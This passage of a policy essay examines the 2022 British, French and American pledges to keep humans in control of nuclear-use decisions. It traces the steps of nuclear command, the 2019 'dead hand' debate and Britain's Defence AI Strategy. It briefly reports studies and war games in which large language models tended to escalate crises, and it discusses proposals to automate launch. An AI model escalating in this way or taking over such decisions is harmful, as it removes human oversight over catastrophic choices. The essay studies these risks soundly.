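# The 2022 US, UK and French statements on human decision authority over nuclear use

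## Who decides on nuclear use, and where machines already help

In 2022 the United Kingdom, France and the United States stated publicly that humans would keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain did so first, in June, in a strategy on artificial intelligence (AI) in defence. The three governments then made the commitment jointly in a working paper dated 29 July, submitted to a conference of the parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). In October the United States repeated it in the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the main public statement of American nuclear policy. The British strategy referred to political control, the joint paper to human control and involvement, and the American review to a human "in the loop". How much each phrase commits a government to depends on which part of a long process it covers.

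That process runs through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a state detects a nuclear attack, decides whether to use (officials say "employ") its own nuclear weapons and carries out the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, estimates that American NC3 consists of about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. According to Lewis and Tertrais's *The Finger on the Button* (2019), NC3 has to meet two conflicting demands. The weapons must always fire when the leader orders it, even in a surprise attack, and they must never fire by accident or without authority.

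Computers have worked inside NC3 since the Cold War, so the 2022 statements could not have meant excluding them, but the technology has changed. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, distinguishes the rule-based systems already in service from machine learning. In a rule-based system, engineers specify beforehand how the program responds to each input, such as raising an alert if a heat reading crosses a threshold. These programs handle predictable inputs well but perform poorly in ambiguous situations. A machine-learning system derives its own rules from example data. In deep learning, the form behind today's large language models, the data passes through many layers of artificial neurons, and even specialists struggle to explain a given output. Saltini judged these models, as they stood in 2023, too opaque and error-prone for critical nuclear functions.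 Governments publish very little about which systems they use and where, so outsiders can mostly write only about what machine learning could do in NC3.

### A nuclear decision, step by step

The American procedure is the best documented. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) reconstructs it for the Federation of American Scientists from official documents and interviews with former officials. Planners designed it mainly for a sudden missile attack on the United States.

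Satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of a missile's rocket motor almost as soon as it ignites and pass the data to ground stations. The stations forward it to NORAD, the US-Canadian aerospace command in Colorado; to Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, which runs the US nuclear forces; and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts can pick up the missiles in mid-flight, roughly ten minutes after launch, and estimate where they will land. Machines already do nearly all of this. According to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, machine learning could sift the same data faster and notice unusual activity earlier, which might give leaders more time. It could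 also miss real attacks or report false ones, as older technology did in 1983, when the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko warning system reported American missiles that did not exist.

Someone then has to judge whether the signal is real. American practice calls for two independent sources that rely on different physics, usually infrared satellites and radar, a requirement known as "dual phenomenology". Computers combine the data, and warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM give their commanders a first estimate of how confident they are that an attack is under way. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that this confidence can be very high but almost never absolute. Machine learning is an obvious candidate to help with this assessment, but a model would be hard to train because it learns from examples and, as Su and colleagues point out, the world has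 had only a handful of nuclear crises.

The president receives advice on a conference call. Duty officers bring in increasingly senior people and, if the warning holds up, eventually the president; in a massive surprise attack they would probably connect the president at once. The STRATCOM commander sets out the strike options from the "black book". These take years to prepare, as the president issues guidance, planners match weapons to targets and lawyers review the result. If no option fits, STRATCOM can draw up a new one during the crisis fairly quickly if it uses only a few weapons, but not if it uses hundreds.

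This stage has the most room for new automation. Software could summarise intelligence, propose targets or rank the options while leaving the choice to the president. Su and colleagues worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion as if it were one's own judgement. They also cite studies and war games in which large language models showed a potential to escalate crises. A leader who has a few minutes and sees only one recommended option may exercise very little judgement, even with full legal authority to decide.

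The time available to decide depends on the scenario. Missiles from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from submarines near the American coast perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide after allowing time for the mechanical steps, the Congressional Research Service reports in a separate paper on launch authority. The president can pick an option, ask for another or wait for the attack to land. The ten-minute estimate applies to a surprise attack, and the Department of Defense wrote in 2022 that there would be time for full deliberation in the scenarios it considered most plausible. The president can also start the process without any warning of attack. In that case there is no such deadline, and former officials expect the officers who take the call to ask many questions.

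Next the president has to prove their identity with a code, which does not itself launch weapons. The code is on a card called the "biscuit", which the president carries or leaves in the "football", a briefcase with the options and secure communications equipment. A military aide carries the football, and a machine at the National Security Agency generates a new code each day.

The command center then converts the order into an Emergency Action Message, an encrypted text of about 150 characters with the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that crews need to authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. The message could go out within a minute. If an attack has destroyed the Pentagon center, aircraft can take over its work and relay the message to submarines, bombers and missile crews. Encrypting and relaying a message in a set format is predictable work that rule-based software handles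 well, and machine learning seems to offer little improvement.

The launch crews act last. They take sealed cards from a safe and compare the codes with those in the message. On a submarine, the launch reportedly needs four people, and the missiles would be ready about 15 minutes after the order. On land, five crews of two officers share control of each squadron of 50 missiles. They enter the number of the strike plan into a computer, which sets the targets, and turn their keys at the same moment. Knight-Boyle notes that two crews are enough, so the missiles would still launch if the other three refused. They could launch as little as two minutes after the order arrived, and nobody could call them back.

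### In, on and out of the loop

Specialists classify automated systems by the human's role. With a human *in* the loop, the process stops at a given step until a person acts. A land-based missile, for example, stays in its silo until officers turn their keys. With a human *on* the loop, the machine proceeds by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A warship's defensive gun in automatic mode, for instance, fires at incoming missiles unless the operator stops it. With the human *out* of the loop, nobody can intervene. An old example is a sea mine that explodes when a hull passes over it.

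Each of these labels describes a single step, and a nuclear decision has at least seven. The officers with the keys are in the loop at the end of the chain, but their task is to check that the order is genuine, not to review the warning that led to it. A state could hand detection, assessment and the drafting of options to machine learning, keep the president and the crews in their current roles, and still truthfully claim to have a human in the loop. Su and colleagues found that states broadly agree on human control over nuclear use but have not defined which actions it covers. One government may take "human control" to mean in the loop while another takes it to mean on the loop.

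### Who gives the order in Washington, London and Paris

In the United States, only the president can order nuclear use. The National Security Council first wrote down this "sole authority" in 1948. The president needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior military officer, advises the president and helps to authenticate the order but is not in the chain of command. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service thinks that in practice doubts about legality would more probably lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

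In Britain, only the prime minister can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The UK government's *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy 2021* justifies this rule as a way to keep the weapons under political control at all times. The government's fact sheet *The UK's nuclear deterrent* says the rule applies even if British forces fire as part of a NATO response, and that the instruction reaches the submarine only through British codes and equipment. After Britain and France agreed in July 2025 to coordinate their nuclear forces more closely, the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that none of this had changed, according to UK Defence Journal's *Only PM controls UK nuclear weapons says minister*. Custom may soften the rule, as an essay in the defence magazine War on the Rocks argues that parliamentary systems expect a prime minister to decide with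 colleagues, whatever the legal position. The essay also argues that France is much closer to the American model.

In France, too, only the president can order nuclear use. The Ministry of Armed Forces' 2026 brochure *La dissuasion nucléaire française* bases this authority on the president's direct election. Dedicated transmission systems let the president send orders straight to the forces.

The three forces put their leaders under very different time pressure. The United States keeps land-based missiles on day-to-day alert and can fire them after its satellites and radars detect incoming missiles but before those missiles land, which is known as launching under attack. The Department of Defense denies that the US missiles are on a "hair trigger" and says the country does not rely on launching under attack, because its forces could absorb a first strike and still respond. Critics doubt that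 a president would feel free to wait. William Perry, a former secretary of defense, and Tom Collina have argued that the force structure pushes the president towards launching, since missiles left in their silos may be lost.

Britain has no such missiles. All its nuclear weapons are on submarines. At least one submarine is always on patrol, normally at several days' notice to fire. France also keeps at least one armed submarine at sea, and it has Rafale aircraft that can carry a nuclear missile. A submarine the enemy cannot find does not have to fire before the enemy's warheads land. The military case for faster, more automated warning and assessment is therefore strongest in the United States, and a promise to keep humans in those steps probably restricts the United States more than Britain.

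### Declaratory policy and the NPT

A state's declaratory policy is what it says publicly about when and how it would use nuclear weapons. The United States says it would consider using them only in "extreme circumstances", to defend its own vital interests or those of its allies and partners. In 2022 it considered and rejected a promise never to use them first. Britain says it would use its weapons only in extreme circumstances of self-defence, including the defence of NATO allies, and is deliberately vague about when, how and on what scale it would act. France describes its deterrent as strictly defensive and meant to protect its vital interests. The 2022 commitments on human control are also declaratory policy, but they concern how a decision on nuclear use is made. They do not rule out any target or circumstance for use, and other governments cannot check by inspection whether the three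 states keep them.

The three states also addressed their joint commitment to the parties to the NPT, which has been in force since 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Diplomats call them the P5, and the three Western ones the P3. The other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return the treaty protects their access to civilian nuclear energy. Article VI obliges all parties, including the five, to pursue negotiations in good faith on nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline. NTI, a research organisation that tracks arsenals, lists this duty among Britain's legal obligations. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have nuclear weapons and are outside the treaty.

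The parties meet about every five years at a Review Conference, with preparatory sessions in between, to review how well they have all kept their commitments. The pandemic delayed the 2020 conference until August 2022. Governments submit working papers to these meetings to put their positions on record, but the papers are not binding.

States without nuclear weapons use the conferences to press the five nuclear-weapon states on Article VI. The five often answer with strategic risk reduction, meaning measures that make nuclear war through accident, misreading or escalation less likely without cutting arsenals. The French Ministry of Armed Forces lists its work with the rest of the P5 on these risks among France's concrete contributions to disarmament. Many of the other parties do not accept risk reduction as a substitute for disarmament. In a 2024 working paper, the New Agenda Coalition, a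 group of states that campaigns for disarmament, blamed the five's lack of progress on disarmament for "unprecedented levels of nuclear risk".

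## Before 2022: an unwritten practice and the first calls to state it

For most of the nuclear age, governments automated large parts of nuclear command but left the order to fire to people. Although they wrote down who could give that order, they rarely wrote that a machine could not, presumably because nobody in office was proposing to let one do so.

### Cold War precedents

From the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union both automated threat detection, logistics, message traffic and missile guidance. According to Lowther and McGiffin's *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), which set off a debate about automated launch, American leaders went no further because a failure would have been so grave. They kept the launch decision, and the harder judgements about whether an attack was real, for humans.

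The warning computers raised false alarms. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into NORAD's live system, and the screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars and found no sign of an attack. During the Oko false alarm of 1983, Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report false. Russia still has a person in a similar position, according to Hruby and Miller's 2021 study for NTI, *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. An automated warning goes to the leadership, while a duty operator can argue over a separate channel that it should go no further. That operator is "on the loop" because the warning goes forward unless someone objects.

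The Soviet Union came closest to automating the launch order. Its Perimeter system, which Western writers call the "Dead Hand", entered service in 1986 in case an attack killed the leadership or cut it off. In Hruby and Miller's account, the system acted only if its sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the leaders. Unless someone deactivated it within a set period, it then passed launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker, who could fire communication rockets that would beam launch codes to the missile silos.

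Perimeter automated the transfer of authority, but most analysts believe it left the final step to people. Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, has described the system as improved and still working. The risk researcher Anthony Barrett has warned that it could mistake a meteorite strike for an American attack, or react to communication lines cut by terrorists. In either case, the officers in the bunker would be a weak safeguard because they would have very little to check the system against.

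### The "dead hand" debate of 2019

In the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the US Department of Defense promised to adapt new technologies for "information display and data analysis" to support presidential decisions, but set no limit on what such tools might do. Hruby and Miller read the passage as a possible hint at AI in decision support.

Lowther, who directed research at an institute in Louisiana, and McGiffin, an associate dean at the Air Force Institute of Technology, wanted to go much further. They published their article in War on the Rocks in August 2019, in their own names.

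They argued that a president would have less and less time to respond to a nuclear attack. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States, and missiles had already cut that to half an hour or less. In their view, newer Russian and Chinese weapons would cut it further. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at five times the speed of sound or more, might hit its target six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles fly low, take roundabout routes and might destroy parts of the command system before anyone detected them. If an attack could land before the president was able to detect it, decide and send orders, an enemy might conclude that a first strike would work, and deterrence would then fail however many weapons the United States had.

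They saw three conventional ways out and disliked all of them:

- The country could build forces able to absorb a surprise attack, for instance by putting missiles on roads and railways. This meant accepting many American deaths and perhaps the loss of the leadership.
- It could strike first once intelligence showed that an attack was imminent.
- It could place its own missiles near Russia and China, so that they faced the same shrinking clock and had a reason to negotiate.

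The fourth way was an AI system that would detect an attack, select a suitable response from those the president had approved in advance, and direct the forces. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged that this went well beyond Perimeter, because the machine would choose the response based on its own assessment of the threat.

They also conceded that AI fails often and that a program cannot learn nuclear war by playing it repeatedly, as one had learned the board game Go. They thought AI was best suited to helping people detect an attack and match it to a plan, and wrote that their main concern was not which option the country chose. Press coverage left out most of these caveats. In *Strangelove redux*, Field (2019) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two wanted to give AI control over the launch button.

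The fullest reply came a month later in the same magazine, where O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, argued that the threat had not changed much. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary long-range missile, but it is slower over a long flight and so gives leaders more time. The nuclear torpedo Poseidon cannot reach Strategic Command, which is inland in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast could surprise Washington, but that had been true for decades. O'Brien thought Russia built the new weapons mainly to get past American missile defences.

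O'Brien's second objection was that an automated command system could not rely on its data. Before a crisis, an adversary has a strong incentive to feed false information to the other side's sensors. Once fighting starts, it may destroy the sensors and communication links. A Go program always has the exact position of the stones, but a command system would have to assess whether its data were accurate. If its designers made it cautious enough not to react to missing or strange data, it would be no faster or surer than the people it replaced.

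O'Brien still saw a use for AI in intelligence work. In 1962 American analysts had photographs of the Soviet ship Aleksandrovsk at a nuclear warhead depot and, later, unloading in Cuba, but they did not connect the two until January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended. Software that made the connection at once would have been invaluable. O'Brien concluded that AI should be "a decision-aid, not the decision-maker itself".

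O'Brien has the stronger argument on the main point. A faster attack endangers the president, the command posts and the missiles in their silos, but not the submarines at sea. A leader could still die before giving an order, which is the older problem that Perimeter addressed, but it has remedies in which a person still decides. O'Brien suggested mobile command posts, in-flight refuelling for the president's aircraft, or sealed letters of instruction aboard submarines. James Winnefeld, a retired American admiral, proposed what he called "decide under attack". While missiles appeared to be in flight, the president would say what should happen if nuclear explosions followed and the president died. The forces would act only after they had confirmed several explosions and some hours had passed.

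The proposal also drew an answer from Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Department of Defense had set up to speed its adoption of AI. At a Georgetown University conference in September 2019, Shanahan said that nobody in the department was a stronger proponent of AI than he was, "but there is one area where I pause", which was nuclear command and control. Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019) records his reply to the claim that America needs a dead hand: "My immediate answer is 'No. We do not.'" He called nuclear command "the ultimate human decision". His center was not involved in modernising NC3.

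These were remarks at a conference and bound nobody. Shanahan also urged care because the technology was immature, an objection that could weaken as the technology improved. In the same talk, he disliked the term "arms control" for AI, which is largely a commercial technology, and preferred to start with international rules and norms of behaviour. A public declaration fits that preference much better than a treaty.

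Refusing to automate the launch decision did not settle how much to automate in the steps before it. In February 2020 Gen. Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who led the US military's Northern Command, told Congress that humans should be "on the loop" rather than "in the loop" for detecting nuclear missiles, because machines are faster. Shanahan later came to see more danger in these earlier steps. In a 2026 speech, *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, the retired general argued that the most serious risks may come from AI shaping what commanders believe rather than from any direct authority over weapons.

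### Doctrine talks and "responsible" nuclear states

While Americans debated the role of machines, diplomats from the five NPT nuclear-weapon states were trying to explain their nuclear policies to one another. *Overcoming disunity* (Hoell and Persbo, 2020) traces these talks to 2008, when the British defence secretary, Des Browne, invited the other four states to a technical conference on verifying disarmament. By the time the five first met, in London in 2009, the agenda had widened. Relations then deteriorated, and they held no formal conference in 2017 or 2018.

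China revived the process, and in Beijing in January 2019 the five agreed their first formal workplan. It covered five subjects: a glossary of nuclear terms, nuclear doctrines, a treaty to end production of fissile material for weapons, the nuclear-weapon-free zone in Southeast Asia, and civilian nuclear energy. It did not include AI. Britain led the work on doctrines. The five exchanged their doctrines before meeting in New York in October 2019, where they gave short national statements and questioned each other. They then postponed a second meeting, which had still not taken place by July 2020, but at their London conference in February 2020 they made the doctrine talks a permanent item.

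It is hard to tell how much these conversations achieved. Officials from all five states said they helped clear up misunderstandings, but declined to give an example when pressed in London. Hoell and Persbo assume that the talks covered Western suspicions that Russia might use a nuclear weapon early to end a war on its own terms, and probably China's growing arsenal. They urged the five states to move on to concrete risk reduction, such as a shared crisis hotline and agreements on handling dangerous military incidents. Critics among the non-nuclear states called the process a talking shop, and Browne, who started it, said in 2014 that Britain had inadvertently created "a cartel".

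A second effort tried to change the language of the nuclear debate. The British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a London think tank, and the University of Birmingham founded a Programme on Nuclear Responsibilities in 2016. *Nuclear Responsibilities* (Brixey-Williams and Wheeler, 2020) argued that debate about nuclear weapons had become an exchange of blame, in which nuclear states accused their rivals of recklessness and non-nuclear states accused all of them of breaking the disarmament bargain. It proposed that governments discuss their responsibilities instead of arguing over who was responsible. In the programme's method, participants first examined how they understood their own duties, then met others to hear how they saw those duties. Between 2018 and 2020 the team tried this with officials and experts from Brazil, Japan, Malaysia, the Netherlands and Britain.

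The British government helped fund this work through its Counter Proliferation and Arms Control Centre, and it had its own interest in the word "responsible". India had worked to present itself as a responsible nuclear power after its 1998 tests. Britain adopted similar language in 2006, when Tony Blair's government was trying to persuade a divided Labour Party to support replacing the Trident submarines and called the country "a responsible steward of nuclear weapons". It did not explain what that required until later. In 2017 the British ambassador Matthew Rowland told an NPT meeting which practices made Britain responsible, including keeping its patrolling submarine at low readiness, leaving its missiles untargeted, halting production of fissile material for weapons and protecting defence networks from cyberattack. Human control of the launch decision would have fitted easily into this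 list, but the passages that Brixey-Williams and Wheeler reproduce do not mention it.

Disarmament campaigners distrusted the idea of a responsible nuclear state. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons called the nuclear states' claims to be responsible "grossly irresponsible", because the weapons might go off accidentally or deliberately as long as they exist. Even William Walker, the scholar who developed the concept of "responsible nuclear sovereignty" in 2010, worried that governments could use it as a pretext for keeping their weapons. Under his concept, a nuclear state owes an exceptional duty of care over its arsenal and must also work towards disarmament. A government that promises human control can claim to meet the duty of care, but the promise does not advance disarmament.

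### 2021: two calls for a declaration

The first prominent official call for such a promise came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created in 2018. It made the call in the fourth chapter of its March 2021 final report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. The Commission recommended that the US government publicly affirm what it described as existing policy, that "only human beings" can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and that it ask Russia and China to promise the same. It wanted the affirmation to appear in the next Nuclear Posture Review and to expressly rule out a decision by an AI-enabled or autonomous system.

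To show that the policy already existed, the Commission cited one sentence from the Pentagon's *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2020*, which states that a decision to use nuclear weapons "requires the explicit authorization of the President of the United States". That sentence establishes who decides, but it does not quite settle whether a machine may carry out a decision the president made months earlier, which is what Lowther and McGiffin had in mind. A president who had signed a list of automatic responses could claim to have authorised them explicitly. The Commission was therefore asking for something slightly stronger than the policy it said it was affirming.

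The Commission expected a statement to show that the United States used military AI responsibly, calm fears of an AI-enabled surprise attack and encourage other states to follow. It admitted that nobody could verify such promises but thought they could still be stabilising, and compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma.

The comparison to a prisoner's dilemma is poor because the Commission's own reasoning describes what game theorists call an assurance game. Each state would rather leave the launch decision to humans as long as it trusts the others to do the same, and it automates only out of fear that they will not. A declaration can help in that situation to the extent that others believe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, an unverifiable promise changes nothing, because each side does better by breaking its promise whatever the other does. The Commission acknowledged two limits. It did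 not know whether Russia and China shared American concerns, and some leaders might automate because they trusted machines more than their own officers to carry out a launch order. A political agreement would probably not sway such leaders.

Arms control specialists had lobbied the Commission for more, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*. They wanted human control over all decisions involving nuclear weapons, and automated "tripwires" in command systems that would block escalatory moves until a human approved them. The association reports that all of their recommendations entered the final report in one form or another. But the Commission's proposed nuclear pledge was narrower than their request. It covers only the authorisation of use, and in a footnote the Commission endorsed AI for early warning, launch detection and combining data from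 several sensors. The Commission also opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, so the nuclear pledge was an exception in a report that broadly favoured military AI.

Britain's Integrated Review, published the same month, tied political control to the prime minister's sole authority. Like the American handbook, it named who decides but did not address whether software might take over part of the decision.

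Hruby and Miller published their NTI study in August 2021. Jill Hruby had directed Sandia National Laboratories, which helps to design American nuclear weapons, and had just become the Department of Energy's under secretary for nuclear security. M. Nina Miller was a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They found no public American statement on automated control of nuclear weapons, five months after the Commission had asked for one. A 2012 Pentagon directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force by autonomous weapons in general, and analysts agreed that the United States would keep humans in the loop for nuclear use. American plans were consistent with that view. For example, the new B-21 bomber was to have an option to fly without a crew, but only on non-nuclear missions. China had published no policy on the matter.

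The study compared four uses of AI in NC3. Hruby and Miller considered communications, including cyber defence, the safest and most useful. They thought decision support would be valuable if its designers managed the risks. Their views on early warning were more mixed, because AI could give leaders more time but, combined with large new sensor networks, could also find mobile missiles before launch. States that depend on such missiles might then adopt a hair-trigger posture. Hruby and Miller judged automated retaliation by far the riskiest use and found it "difficult to justify why a nuclear war would be better fought at machine speed". They still expected it to tempt some governments, especially those with small forces, vulnerable communications or a leader whom an enemy might kill first.

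They proposed that every nuclear-armed state declare its position and offered three model sentences: that humans would always authorise nuclear use, that the state would not develop fully autonomous nuclear weapons, and that any AI system advising on nuclear decisions would always include non-nuclear responses among its options. The third covers an earlier stage of the process than the Commission's pledge does, when a leader is given options to choose from and automation bias is a risk.

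Hruby and Miller also took up a suggestion by the nuclear policy experts Jessica Cox and Heather Williams that the five nuclear-weapon states make emerging technology, including AI, a standing topic of their annual talks. The five states' leaders did not mention AI in their January 2022 joint statement on preventing nuclear war.

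## Britain, June 2022: the Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy

Britain was the first of the three governments to make such a declaration. On 15 June 2022 the Ministry of Defence published its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a plan of more than 60 pages for bringing AI into every part of defence. Most of it concerns recruitment, data, research and work with industry. In the foreword the defence secretary, Ben Wallace, pointed to Russia's invasion of Ukraine that February and argued that Britain must not let its adversaries get ahead in AI.

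The nuclear commitment takes up two sentences near the end, in section 5.3.1, "AI, Strategic Systems and Deterrence". The ministry promised to ensure, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". It then strongly encouraged other nuclear states to make a similar commitment. The executive summary also ends with the promise but omits the appeal to other states.

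A year earlier, a group of British researchers had asked for considerably more. In *Future Proof*, a report on extreme risks to the country, Ord, Mercer and colleagues (2021) urged the ministry to keep AI out of NC3 altogether. They argued from the history of nuclear near misses that automation could raise the risk of an accidental launch without matching benefits. They recommended that the ministry work out how to make such a commitment credible, make it, and then press for a multilateral agreement. They also wanted Britain to renounce cyber operations, including spying, against the nuclear command systems of NPT members. Section 5.3.1 of the strategy contains a public promise and an appeal to other states, but it leaves the ministry free to use AI in NC3 and does not restrict cyber operations.

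### The argument around the promise

The section begins with strategic stability, which roughly means that no nuclear state sees an advantage in striking first. The UK Ministry of Defence warned that new weapons of mass destruction, or AI in strategic systems, could undermine it. Cyberattacks and threats to communications and early-warning satellites were already complicating deterrence, and AI might make matters worse by encouraging "machine-speed escalation".

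In an earlier section on military AI in general, the ministry explained how this might happen. It expected AI-enabled forces to operate faster and sometimes to behave in unintended ways because of unpredictable interactions between systems, enemy tampering or malfunctions. States that rushed new equipment into service might neglect safety. With fewer people involved, clashes could start more easily and then escalate.

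The ministry also thought AI could make nuclear war less likely, since more complex modelling and better-informed decisions would reduce the risk of miscalculation. It did not say which nuclear systems it meant for either effect, which matters because the same application can have both. Saltini (2023), in *UK thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, a review for the European Leadership Network, gives the example of AI that processes surveillance data. It gives a leader a better picture of events when it works, but a worse one if an adversary deceives it. Saltini found the official treatment of strategic stability superficial.

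The ministry saw possible benefits, so it had a reason not to promise to keep AI out of its strategic systems. The words "regardless of any use" leave open whether Britain uses AI there.

Elsewhere in the strategy, the ministry listed "machine-speed responses to threats" among the results it wanted from AI. It described a 2021 exercise in Estonia, where machine-learning software helped British soldiers plan, as one of the first steps towards command and control at machine speed. The promise of human control over nuclear weapons does little about the escalation that such speed might cause. A prime minister could have full control of the nuclear weapons and still face a conventional clash that had escalated faster than people could respond. To reduce that risk, the ministry proposed codes of conduct and other confidence-building measures, and said it was critical to talk to potential adversaries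 as well as allies.

The ministry copied its pledge to champion strategic risk reduction, and to seek dialogue among nuclear states and between nuclear and non-nuclear states, almost word for word from the 2021 Integrated Review. The review had listed misinterpretation and miscalculation as dangers, and the ministry added "error". It also made two new pledges, to study how AI affects the links between cyber, space and nuclear matters, and to promote international dialogue on AI-related strategic risks. It named no forum or date for that dialogue. It was more specific about autonomous weapons, naming a UN convention as the place for talks and saying it was open to new reporting or verification mechanisms.

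The section ends with a deterrent warning, one paragraph after the ministry asks other nuclear states for a matching promise. If an adversary used AI to threaten or attack Britain, the government would consider both the harm done and how the adversary had used AI when deciding how to respond.

### What "political" adds to "human"

The phrase "human political control" adds "human" to an older formula. The UK government's *2010 to 2015 government policy* (2015) stated that British nuclear weapons "remain under political control at all times". This referred to independence, since the same passage explains that Britain does not need American or NATO permission to use its deterrent. The 2021 review linked the formula to the prime minister's sole authority, but neither text applied it to AI.

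In 2022 the ministry put "human" in front of its old formula on political control and added the clause about AI. It also turned a description of existing practice into a promise to preserve that control whatever technology it adopted. The 2022 passage does not name the prime minister, but the connection is clear enough, and a minister's 2025 answer on Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Weapons* (2025) page gives the rule on the prime minister and the promise together.

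A promise of political control goes further than a promise of human control, because it rules out a launch decision by a military officer acting alone as well as one by a machine. An officer could once have made that decision in Britain. The Nautilus Institute's *United Kingdom Nuclear Weapon Command, Control and Communications*, by a former naval officer who worked on the subject in government, describes the arrangements before submarines took over the deterrent in the late 1960s. The prime minister could authorise the release of the weapons, as could ministers nominated as deputies and, in the last resort, the commander of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command. An order from that commander would have met a requirement for a human in the loop without any politician's approval.

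The word "political" specifies who must be in control but, like "in the loop", does not specify how much of the work before the decision a machine may do. Christopher King, a UN disarmament official, raised this problem at a House of Lords hearing in June 2023 (Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He said that even where humans control the use of nuclear weapons, they need accurate information and as much time as possible. Britain's submarines give a prime minister more time than an American president might have, so the quality of the information is probably the greater worry for Britain.

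The promise seems broader than the one the American AI commission had proposed the year before, which covered only the authorisation of nuclear use. Control of the weapons "at all times" could also include peacetime matters such as patrols and targeting. But the ministry defined neither "control" nor "strategic systems", and even specialists have read more into the sentence than its wording supports. James Johnson, a nuclear strategy scholar at the University of Aberdeen, told the same hearing that the strategy stressed keeping AI systems in nuclear command "firmly under political human control". The ministry promised control of the weapons, and mentioned strategic systems only to allow for AI in them.

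### The companion paper

On the same day, the UK Ministry of Defence published *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a policy statement on how it would use AI. The statement took almost the opposite approach to limits, comparing AI to electricity. Engineers who plan a major system first decide what it should do, and deal with electrical safety as they design, build and operate it. The ministry likewise wanted AI safety to come from its normal processes and not from "early self-imposed limitations", which it expected to be arbitrary and soon out of date.

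The ministry therefore did not rule out AI in weapons, but it required "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets, with the degree of involvement to be decided case by case. A person might supervise the weapon in real time or only set its operating limits beforehand. The ministry argued that constant supervision could be an unnecessary constraint. A ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, for example, may need defences that fire faster than any human could react. But in an annex on autonomous weapons, the ministry stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them.

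The paper does not mention nuclear weapons. Its three annexes cover ethical principles, the membership of an advisory panel and autonomous weapons, and none repeats the strategy's promise. The omission does not cancel that promise, since the ministry told readers to use the two documents together, but the ministry's fullest explanation of human control was not written with nuclear weapons in mind.

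The nuclear sentence is itself an early, self-imposed limit. For other weapons, the form of human control can vary with the system and the mission, and the human can be an operator or whoever sets the parameters. For nuclear weapons, the ministry fixed the requirement in advance and reserved control for politicians. It could do this without much inconsistency because the sentence restricts an outcome without restricting the technology. A rule that politicians stay in control can therefore survive any change of software, including changes that might make a ban on machine learning in early warning look outdated in ten years. The drawback is that the rule does not identify any system that Britain has agreed not to build.

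The two documents also leave a gap when read together. If setting a weapon's parameters beforehand counts as control, a prime minister could in theory approve automatic responses in advance, much as Lowther and McGiffin had proposed for the United States. "Political control" cannot forbid every advance decision, because British prime ministers already write sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. A commander, though, still has to read the letter and act on it. The words "human" and "at all times" count strongly against an automatic launch, since it would be hard to claim that politicians were still in control if a machine acted on old instructions and no person could stop it. The sentence very probably excludes a British "dead hand", but only by implication, whereas the American commission had wanted an express exclusion.

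The companion paper is more useful than the nuclear sentence on the steps before a launch decision. In its ethical principle on responsibility, the ministry acknowledged that AI can complicate human control by sorting and filtering the information that decision-makers see. Another principle requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs. The ministry applied these principles to all uses of AI in defence, so they should cover software that informs a nuclear decision. But the required level of understanding can vary with a person's role, and the ministry did not discuss what a prime minister would need to know about a system reporting an attack.

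### Parliament and the critics

Jeremy Quin, the minister for defence procurement, launched the strategy in a short written statement to Parliament, *Defence AI Strategy Launch* (Quin, 2022). He promised to modernise the forces rapidly, secure Britain's "military edge" and support the country's AI industry. The statement mentions "strategic deterrence" once, in a list of security problems that AI raises, and omits the promise on nuclear weapons. Quin gave more attention to the ethics of military AI and to the companion paper.

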